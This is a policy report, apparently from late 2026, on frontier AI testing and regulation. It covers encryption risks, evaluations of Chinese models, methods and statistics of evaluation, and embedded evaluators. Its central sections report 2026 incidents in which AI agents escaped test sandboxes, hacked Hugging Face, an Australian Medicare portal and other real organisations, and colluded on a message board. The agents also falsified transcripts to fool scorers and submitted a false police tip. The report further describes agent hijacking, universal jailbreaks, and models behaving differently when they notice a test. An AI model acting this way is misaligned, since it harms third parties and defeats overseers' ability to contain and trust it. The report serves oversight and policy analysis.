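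The American deadlines apply to government agencies, but banks are under pressure too. The Bank of England told lenders on 2 December to switch to post-quantum cryptography as soon as possible, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Presses Lenders to Adopt Post-Quantum Cryptography Fast* (2026). Meghji argues in *Is the U.S. Banking System Ready for a Post-Quantum Future?* (2026) that the hardest deadline for American banks comes from foreign supervisors and SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment messages.

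Banks face the same dilemma here as with patches. Soghoian warns that a rushed switch would cost more than a planned one and could take important systems down. Applications and devices may each contain their own cryptography, so a bank first has to find it all. Whitehouse said post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. He said people whose devices update automatically will get it without doing anything and generally shouldn't worry about their bank accounts. He also expected the new method to remain beyond criminals' reach.

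The American agencies are less optimistic about the long run and expect AI capabilities to spread to cybercriminals and hostile states, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). In this case the developers found the weaknesses and disclosed them voluntarily. A less careful developer could release an equally capable model without checking whether it can break encryption, and a customer might be the first to discover that it can.

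### Chinese open-weight models

An American testing law would not stop a Chinese company from publishing a dangerous model. CAISI therefore tests Chinese models, usually after their release.

| Chinese model | Date of evaluation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Autumn 2025 | American models solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Late 2025 | Weaker at software and hacking tasks than GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 |
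| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | Solved 32% of hacking puzzles, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Reached step 17 of 32 in The Last Ones on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models |

The 2025 DeepSeek evaluation used 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. This puts the model's users at risk, even if they have no bad intentions. CAISI also found that Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

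CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models. To combine different tests, it estimated each model's ability and each problem's difficulty. A model's chance of solving a problem depends on the gap between the two. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 for ability and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a problem that DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving.

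The gap varied greatly by subject. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 97% of the problems in one mathematics competition, close to GPT-5.5's 100%, but did much worse on hacking puzzles, though CAISI estimated that score from only part of the test. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with American ones released about two months earlier. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance and kept some private, so DeepSeek could not have trained its model on the answers to those.

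CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American technology, so its comparisons that favour American models deserve close scrutiny. CAISI's joint work with AISI on Kimi K3 eases this concern.

Chinese developers may be catching up partly by learning from American models. In September, CISA, the NSA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of sending millions of requests to Claude, GPT and other American models and using the answers to train their own (Help Net Security, *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, 2026). The agencies said the Chinese government likely knew. If they are right, a capability that an American company sells with safeguards can reappear months later in an open-weight model that lacks them.

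The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) fears dependence on Chinese models as well as hacking. It compares the models to equipment from the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, which American phone networks bought because it was cheap and later had to remove at great expense. It also warns that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss.

Chinese developers have recently become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of new models, and that Alibaba released its latest flagship model without its weights. This followed a Chinese government proposal to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. These changes may slow the spread of hacking ability, but models that people have already downloaded remain available.

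American testing also has to be quick to be useful. A former official who led the State Department's AI diplomacy writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. By contrast, the British and American institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3 before its weights came out.

### Tests that depend on secrets

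CAISI published its methods and scores for these models. Security agencies argue that other tests have to stay inside government, because the people who write and judge them need classified information.

Much of the science behind nuclear weapons is secret, so an AI company's staff may be unable to tell whether a model's answers about them are correct. A good set of test questions could itself reveal which facts matter. In 2025 Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's nuclear weapons, on a filter to separate worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The filter classified 96% of conversations correctly in early tests.

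A similar argument applies to hacking. An agency may know which software controls a missile or a power station and which of that software's flaws remain unpatched, while a developer can test its model only on systems it has access to. This is part of the reasoning behind the NSA's classified test of AI models' hacking ability.

Agencies also know more than companies about adversaries, and how much a model helps an attacker depends on what the attacker could already do. Suppose intelligence shows that a terrorist group has the materials for a weapon but lacks one laboratory skill. A model that teaches this skill is more dangerous than its average biology score would indicate, but it adds little if the group already has the skill. A company without the intelligence can't tell which is the case.

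Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find, however. When a government announces only that a model is dangerous or safe, outsiders can't check how many attempts the testers made, how they chose the threshold or whether another team would get the same result. Even the developer may not learn enough to fix any problem the testers found.

Security agencies also have a conflict of interest, because they use software flaws to spy. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of the encryption weaknesses that AI companies disclosed. He has no evidence that it did, and says only people with access to classified information could answer. He notes that Bloomberg reported in 2014, citing two anonymous sources, that the NSA had known about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in encryption software, for at least two years and had used it. The NSA denied this. The government has a process for deciding whether to disclose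 flaws it finds, but Soghoian argues that the process favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption.

Because of secrecy, the public can check only one of the two encryption discoveries. Anthropic shared its lattice results with outside cryptographers two weeks before publication, a panel of 21 published its assessment, and anyone can now look for errors in the work. Officials won't name the algorithms involved in the other discovery, so the public has to trust them. As Soghoian understands it, the cryptographers who know more are sworn to secrecy.

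Governments could let independent experts with security clearance review classified tests, or publish the methods while keeping the questions secret. Legislators can also question the evidence in classified briefings, though they can't tell the public what they learn. On 30 November two Democrats in the House of Representatives, James Walkinshaw and Bennie Thompson, asked for such a briefing with Anthropic, OpenAI and government officials on whether AI could break encryption.

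## What did the agent break-ins of 2026 add to the case?

Much of the case for testing AI models concerns people who might misuse them. In 2026, AI agents also broke into real computer systems without being told to, often while their developers were testing them. METR has documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents did things their users did not want, escaped from tests or made up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

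### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to find out the most the models could do, and intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. There were 198 problems that none of its models had ever solved, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and some of them may be impossible.

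Agents stuck on these problems looked for ways to cheat. They exploited flaws in OpenAI's systems to exchange messages and reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three researchers from METR and the non-profit Redwood Research counted about 1,200 agents on an improvised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

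By then the agents could produce the hidden text for any problem. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to reject answers they had obtained by cheating, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the program. OpenAI's version did not check for cheating, so the attack did not raise the agents' scores.

The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and copied private test material into a public dataset. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

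An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not realise what this meant, and testing resumed after repairs. Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were responsible and said so publicly on 21 July.

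Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and studied more than a thousand transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say the report notes any important removals. They did not examine how OpenAI handled the warnings, so the public has only the company's account of that.

### The Australian Medicare portal

The Medicare break-in happened earlier but became known later. In June, OpenAI gave an internal agent a research task about public spending on medicine in Australia. The agent failed to get non-public data from one government body, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Unlike the agents working on ExploitGym, it had not been told to hack anything, so more secure hacking tests would not have prevented the break-in.

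The agent accessed unpublished aggregate statistics and parts of the portal's internal files, and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from documents released in the Australian parliament. The break-in took place on 19 June. OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs, but did not email the responsible agency until 10 September. The email went to an address meant for security tips from the public, and the agency's staff took almost 36 hours to notice it. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

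OpenAI attributed its part of the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the company but also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion.

### Claude on real websites

OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet, Fortune (2026) reported. Claude had been working on capture-the-flag exercises run with the security company Irregular. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations.

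Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026) reports that one model uploaded malicious software that ran on 15 systems before it was removed. The earliest incident was in April, but Anthropic did not begin its review until 23 July. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a later search of those transcripts found four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner.

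Anthropic first described the problem as a failure of containment. In September it also faulted the models, which tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet and would take harmful actions to complete a task. Fixing the network would not correct either tendency. Anthropic has asked METR to investigate independently.

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed more cases, which it considers much less serious. Claude Mythos Preview exploited a flaw in a university's server to finish a calculation, and other models submitted real government forms or obtained data without paying the usual fee. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* notes that one case arose while an Anthropic researcher was using Mythos 5, outside any evaluation.

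In the best-known of these cases, which involved no hacking, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, Claude submitted a tip claiming to remember someone who matched the description, although the page did not describe a suspect. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in to websites but did not mention submitting forms.

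Claude sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, and the police heard about it on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The tip itself went into the site's spam and never reached the police, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026). The model, Haiku 4.5, is one of Anthropic's cheaper ones, so a law covering only frontier models might not apply to a case like this.

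### Meta and the outside testers

Irregular was also testing Meta's Muse Spark model when a configuration error gave the model internet access. The model exploited a flaw in another company's system and reportedly made changes there, according to *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026). Meta learned of the break-in from Irregular and confirmed it on 5 August, after the news site The Information reported it. Gold doesn't say when the break-in happened, so it is unclear how long it went undisclosed. Meta promised a full account once it had the facts.

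A day earlier, OpenAI (2026) had disclosed a similar case. The fictional target in one of Irregular's tests happened to have the same name as a real website, and an OpenAI model attacked the real one. Problems in Irregular's tests had so far led models from three developers to enter outsiders' systems. A shared tester's mistakes can affect several developers, much as a shared supplier's failures can affect several banks.

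Government testers had trouble too. On 25 July AISI began a hacking test with internet access switched on so that agents could download tools as a real attacker would. It did not tell them how they could use that access. *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that one agent created fake online identities to pressure a real person into approving malicious code. AISI identified 19 unsanctioned events, two involving an OpenAI model. It noticed the activity after three days and then contained it within about an hour.

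### How long did it take to find out?

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer or tester found it | When outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | Hugging Face noticed it first; OpenAI admitted its role on 21 July |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Agency emailed on 10 September; public told on 24 September |
| Claude in Irregular's tests | From April | After 23 July | Public told on 30 July |
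| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | Police told on 7 October; public told on 9 October |
| AISI's test | From 25 July | 28 July | OpenAI told on 3 August; public told on 4 August |

These delays support compulsory incident reporting, but in some cases a deadline alone would have achieved little. If a law had required companies to notify victims within three days of discovering an incident, the Australian agency would have heard after 57 days instead of 83, and the Philadelphia police after 75 instead of 81. Most of the delay came before the company knew about the incident, so the law would also need to require companies to monitor their agents.

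OpenAI already had a suitable monitoring system but did not run it on the ExploitGym tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company now requires such monitoring whenever it trains or tests tool-using models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system the company has built to block attempts to escape a test and alert a person. Both companies adopted these measures voluntarily, and a less careful competitor could choose not to.

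### Rules for testing and internal use

A law that required tests only before release could have missed the Hugging Face attack. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Its agents caused the damage during an evaluation, and OpenAI traced some of the behaviour to training in May. To cover this kind of risk, a rule would have to apply when a developer first gives a powerful model tools and network access, even if only the developer's own staff will use the model.

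More testing can also mean more accidents, because testers often switch off safeguards to measure hacking ability. OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and software during ExploitGym could make its models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. A law that required every developer to run such tests, without specifying how to isolate and monitor them, might lead to more break-ins. The AISI case suggests that government testers should follow the same isolation and monitoring rules as developers.

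Tests before release can still help find these tendencies. After the attack, OpenAI created an evaluation that measures how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure, and a government could ask for the result before a release. But Anthropic discovered Claude's behaviour in Irregular's tests only because it went back over its records, so a test is not enough if nobody examines how the model got its answer.

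Incident reports could also help other developers avoid the same mistake. METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. These researchers would be able to run the models involved and study their training data. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Trump administration officials said in October they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties.

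Good records are essential for this, and some of the Hugging Face agents tried to interfere with theirs. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied expressed interest in tampering with their transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts contained some successful falsification. The falsified parts were small, and the agents reasoned about fooling the scoring program, with no sign that they were trying to deceive people. Such a transcript could still mislead an investigator.

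### How serious were the incidents?

The details of these events also support a milder reading. The known damage was small in most cases, with no evidence of stolen patient records in Australia and no police time wasted on the false tip. The Irregular cases began with human error, and the models mostly used basic techniques. According to *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026), Anthropic found no evidence in its July cases that the models had goals of their own or had deliberately tried to escape. Anthropic describes most of the behaviour in its October report as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it should stop.

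Persistence explains much of what happened, but in the Hugging Face attack the agents did more than persist at their own tasks. Some took risks that were likely to make them fail their own task, because the results might help the others. Some continued after writing that the attack was probably unauthorised. A few refused to take part, but more than 90% of the agents active on the message board at the height of the attack joined it. OpenAI (2026) itself called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident".

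The damage was also small partly because of where the agents went. An agent that broke into a bank's payment system to complete a research task could cause far more harm with the same behaviour. Unlike a criminal who needs the bank to survive and pay, an agent trying to pass a test has no reason to limit the damage. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee cited the incidents in September when it repeated its call for financial firms to prepare.

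The companies deserve some credit for disclosure. Anthropic searched its records voluntarily, and OpenAI gave outside investigators more than a thousand transcripts. But OpenAI's agents had also taken over a dormant German wiki, where outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts. OpenAI acknowledged this only after others had made it public, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported that unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks.

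Voluntary disclosure also puts the more open companies at a disadvantage. A developer that searches millions of transcripts and publishes what it finds gets bad headlines, while one that never looks can truthfully say it knows of no incidents. A legal duty to look and report would reduce that disadvantage among the companies it covered.

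## How is a frontier model tested, and what can the result prove?

Developers discovered several of the 2026 break-ins by reviewing old records. In a planned evaluation, testers instead start with a harm they fear and build tasks to find out whether a model could cause it.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Testers first choose which threats to test for. The AI Security Institute (AISI) lists hacking, dangerous chemistry and biology, and escape from human control, among others. Each threat is too broad to test directly, so testers divide it into tasks an attacker would have to complete. In biology, AISI tests separately whether a model can find DNA sequences in online databases, write a laboratory procedure, and advise someone whose experiment has gone wrong. In hacking, it tests single skills and then whole attacks, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview.

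Next, testers need access to the model, and AISI and CAISI depend on agreements with developers to get it. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside testers use early checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Early access leaves time to fix problems, though customers may get a later, stronger copy than the one tested. Ideally, testers get a version without safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. They also get the version with safeguards, so that they can measure how hard a criminal would have to work to get the same help.

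Testers then build the tasks. AISI has more than 280 open-ended questions in biology and a similar number in chemistry. Questions are easy to repeat, but a model can answer correctly without being able to apply the answer. AISI therefore also asks for complete laboratory procedures and gives agents practice networks to act in. It keeps the details of its most dangerous tasks secret so that they don't help anyone misuse a model.

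Elicitation is the work testers do to get the best performance they can from a model. For the simulated attacks, AISI gave Mythos Preview network access, told it to attack and let it use many tokens. Testers may also try different instructions and tools. They repeat each task because a model can fail once and succeed the next time. AISI usually runs each task ten times.

A computer can easily score a test in which the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of text. On a simulated network, AISI counts how many steps of the attack the model completed. Written work is harder to judge. AISI uses AI graders to mark laboratory procedures from 1 to 10, and a mark below 5 means the procedure lacks something essential. It checked some of the procedures in a real laboratory to make sure a good mark meant a workable procedure.

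A model's score means little until testers compare it with what people can do. Experts, most of them with doctorates, scored 38% on AISI's biology questions and 48% on its chemistry questions. A model that answers half the biology questions correctly therefore outscores the experts. For hacking tasks, testers use the time a human specialist would need as the comparison, but AISI has only a few timings for its longest tasks.

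Finally, testers report their findings and test again after the developer makes changes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes how CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a customer's behalf. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities but at first thought the product's other defences made them useless to an attacker. It then combined them with "agent hijacking", in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the agent's computer and impersonate the customer on other websites.

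OpenAI says the two organisations exchanged results quickly so it could fix such flaws. A retest should include variations of the attack as well as the original, since a fix may block one set of planted instructions but not the same instructions in different words.

### What the numbers can prove

A low success rate offers limited reassurance, because an attacker can keep trying. A model that succeeds on 2% of single attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Testers who made only ten attempts would have an 82% chance of seeing no success, and might wrongly conclude that the model couldn't do the task.

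This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. That may be wrong. If the 2% is an average over 50 different targets, the model might break into one of them every time and never into the other 49. A hundred attempts on any of those 49 would then all fail. Testers should therefore publish results for each task as well as the average.

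The attacker also has to recognise which attempt worked. This is easy in hacking, where a working exploit gives the attacker access to the machine. In biology, a bad laboratory procedure may look just like a good one until somebody has spent weeks following it.

Showing that a safeguard almost never fails takes many more attempts. A model that fails on 1% of dangerous requests would still refuse all 300 in a test about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So at the usual 95% confidence, 300 refusals out of 300 cannot rule out a failure rate of up to about 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures over a million such requests.

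As a rule of thumb, after n attempts without a failure, the highest failure rate still consistent with the result is about 3/n. To show that a safeguard fails less than once in a million requests, testers would need about three million requests without a failure. The true rate could be far lower than 3/n, or even zero, but the test can't establish that. This estimate holds only if the test requests resemble the ones the model will later receive, but an attacker deliberately looks for requests that the testers didn't think of.

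Small samples also make it hard to compare models. The first version of Mythos Preview finished AISI's simulated company attack in three of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%. The newer version finished it in six of ten, which is consistent with 26% to 88%. These ranges overlap so much that the difference could be luck. The number of steps completed is more informative, because it distinguishes an attempt that nearly succeeded from one that failed at the start.

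One genuine success proves that a model can do something under the conditions of the test, but a hundred failures show only that the testers didn't get it to do so with the tools they used.

### How a good result can mislead

A model may behave better because it recognises a test. According to the Greek news site LiFO, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, showed signs of noticing that a conversation was unnatural in about 13% of automated test scenarios. In one scenario, it told the testers that it thought they were testing it. Models that realise they are being tested tend to follow their rules more strictly, so testers may underestimate how often they would break those rules elsewhere. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI also showed that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated.

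Testers respond by making scenarios more realistic and by reading the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. They can also study records of ordinary work, where there is no test to recognise. These methods help, but a model can suspect a test without writing that down, and some agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified parts of their own records. Frequent exposure to realistic tests may also make a model more likely to mistake real systems for simulated ones. Claude broke into real companies during Irregular's exercises partly because it misread evidence that it had reached the real internet.

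Weak elicitation can hide a model's abilities. AISI keeps a low token limit when it estimates time horizons, because the best models would otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate a trend. This limit understates what those models can do. A simple scaffold can also hide ability, though AISI has seen signs that the performance gap between simple and elaborate scaffolds is closing.

The usual remedy is to repeat the test with more tokens and better tools and see whether the score is still rising. If it is, the published figure is a minimum. Testers still cannot measure what the model could do with tools that do not exist yet.

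Safeguards can fail against attacks invented after testing. AISI looks for "universal jailbreaks", which get round a model's safeguards in general instead of for one request. The fortyfold difference in effort it found between two models was an increase from minutes to several hours of an expert's time. A determined criminal can spend that long finding a jailbreak, then share the method with people who have no skill.

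AISI shares its findings so that developers can strengthen their safeguards. Developers also monitor for misuse after release, and those monitoring systems need testing too. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring of agents, and METR later ran a similar exercise at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research. Both exercises found new weaknesses. Developers can fix these, so repeated testing makes attacks harder, but it doesn't show that no attack would work.

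A developer can also upgrade a model after testers have finished with it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. AISI warns that large jumps in ability can happen without a new model release. Testers can repeat their work after each important change if the developer tells them about it and they have enough staff. Otherwise, they can only allow for some later improvement when they judge whether a model is safe to release.

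These remedies mostly depend on the developer's control of the model, which it gives up when it publishes the weights. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, noted that OpenAI could no longer enforce safeguards on the two open-weight models it released that year or withdraw anyone's access to them. The company offered $500,000 in prizes for finding new flaws, but these findings could not repair copies already downloaded.

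Before an open-weight release, testers can remove the model's safeguards and train it further on the dangerous task, as a criminal would do afterwards. This gives a more realistic estimate of the risk than testing the model as published. But the developer must still decide on release using the methods known at the time, and cannot withdraw the model if somebody finds a better method a year later.

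### Which financial and security risks can a test detect?

Testers can measure some of the dangers to banks and governments well and others hardly at all.

| Risk | What testers can find out | What they would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Which flaws and practice networks the model can exploit | Whether the defenders of a particular company would stop it |
| Help with biological weapons | Whether novices do harmless but similar tasks better with the model | Whether anyone could build a working weapon |
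| Agents that exceed their instructions | How often the model does so in staged situations | What it would do in a situation nobody staged |
| Breaking encryption | Whether the model finds an attack in the time allowed | Whether a longer search would find one |
| Disruption of the banking system | Whether the model can break into a copy of one bank's network | How many banks share the flaw, and how they would react to missing payments |
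| Herding or collusion among AI traders | How copies of one model trade with each other | How the model would trade alongside other companies' models |

Hacking suits testing because it is clear whether an attack has worked, testers can use simulated networks, and results can be compared with those of human specialists. The tests still need constant updating. AISI said in April that networks without defences would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the best models.

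A model's ability to break encryption is harder to test because the most worrying result would be an attack that nobody knows about, so testers can't write down the answer in advance. They can only ask the model to look for one. Mathematicians can check any attack it finds, but if it finds nothing, the encryption may still be weak.

A banking crisis also depends on things outside the model, such as how quickly banks install patches and which suppliers they share. Testers could make their work more relevant by building a practice network from software that banks use. Supervisors could then find out which banks run that software and include this in a simulation of missed payments like the one by Eisenbach and colleagues. The resulting estimate would depend on many assumptions about how banks and customers behave, and a high score on AISI's existing networks does not provide such an estimate.

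### Who has the staff and the computers?

Few organisations can test a frontier model properly. A tester needs staff who understand both AI and the danger being tested, enough computing power to run long attempts at a task, and security good enough to protect an unreleased model. For nuclear weapons and some kinds of hacking, it also needs classified information.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI has attracted good technical staff although it pays less than private companies, and that it has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. They warn against overstretching its staff. AISI also gives away its testing software, Inspect, which other governments' institutes and independent evaluators already use, so a new testing body doesn't have to start from nothing. The harder tasks still take a long time to make. Zero Energy took five months to make, while the American voluntary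 scheme gives the government at most 30 days with a model. Testers therefore have to prepare tasks before they know which model they will test.

Independent testing groups have grown quickly. In August METR reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months. It also disclosed that earlier in the year attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and, in a later incident, had searched its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an organisation that holds companies' secrets and tests their unreleased models will attract more capable attackers.

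Investigators also have more material than people can read. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had to hand much of their analysis to AI agents, and one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) uses this to question how complete the investigation was. More time would help, but anyone investigating thousands of agents will face the same problem.

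### What embedded evaluators may see and publish

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. This could help with several of the problems above. An evaluator who can read training records and see how agents behave in the company's everyday work relies less on staged tests that a model might recognise.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings.

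Earlier in the year, the outside evaluator METR (2026) had received an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. METR reviewed the February version and a March revision, and published an account of how its two reviews differed. Readers could therefore see that the company's argument had changed during the review, which a single final verdict would not have shown.

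In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are narrower. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Apollo Research will look for signs that models work against their developers. The table compares the terms of these agreements with those of Anthropic's agreements with METR and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats.

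| Evaluator | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most of what the company's risk teams see, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Its findings, with narrow redactions that it can publicly dispute |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for reviewing one chapter of a risk report | What Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for four months | Two reports, from which OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information |
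| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models and selected tests and records, for six weeks | Results on released models only, with redactions |

METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers a single large training run. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi compares this to contract work and notes that none of the four organizations with agreements will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. He still welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily.

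Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantial discussion. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that employees help outsiders find things the outsiders have missed, and that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

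Some limits on publication are reasonable. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense when a report describes a working attack, but much less when it says that the company broke its own rules. Apollo's agreement bars OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and lets Apollo explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

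A more serious gap in Transluce's terms is that it could not publish the result if it found a danger in a model that OpenAI used only internally, like the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack. It could tell the company and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

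## Why require testing by law instead of relying on agreement?

Developers already test their models, and some have voluntarily let outsiders check the results. Anyone who wants a law therefore has to explain why developers would test too little if left to themselves. The usual argument runs like this:

1. Most of the damage a frontier model could do would fall on people who neither make it nor buy it.
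2. The developer knows more about the model than anyone else, so those people can't judge the danger or bargain for more care.
3. A developer that holds back a model for testing can lose customers to a rival that doesn't.
4. A voluntary scheme does not cover a developer that refuses to join.
5. Developers will therefore test less than would be worthwhile for society, and agreements will not fully solve this.

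Economists call harm to outsiders an externality, which is a kind of market failure. In July, Bailey (2026, *Growth and regulation*) listed correcting market failures as one of the purposes of regulation.

The break-ins of 2026 support the point about knowledge, since the Australian government did not know that an agent had entered its Medicare portal until OpenAI told it. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, asked for more public information about what models can do, how well safeguards work and what has gone wrong (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 partly in protest, wanted Congress to require developers to disclose their incident logs (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*).

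Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, writes that developers are in an intense commercial and geopolitical race and that progress is outpacing their understanding of the technology (Hassabis, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*). If several developers want to test for longer but each fears losing customers to the others, a law that applies to all of them could let them do it.

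Under a voluntary agreement, one developer that stays out can pose more risk than all those that join. Suppose four developers each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and a fifth, more careless one has a 3% chance. The chance of at least one disaster is about 7%. If the four join a scheme that halves their risk, that chance falls to about 5%. If the fifth joins too, it falls to about 3.5%. Developers that join can also leave. Krishnan reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed the "morally binding" safety pledge that companies had just made at the White House, because they could simply stop being morally bound.

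### A test worth doing that nobody does

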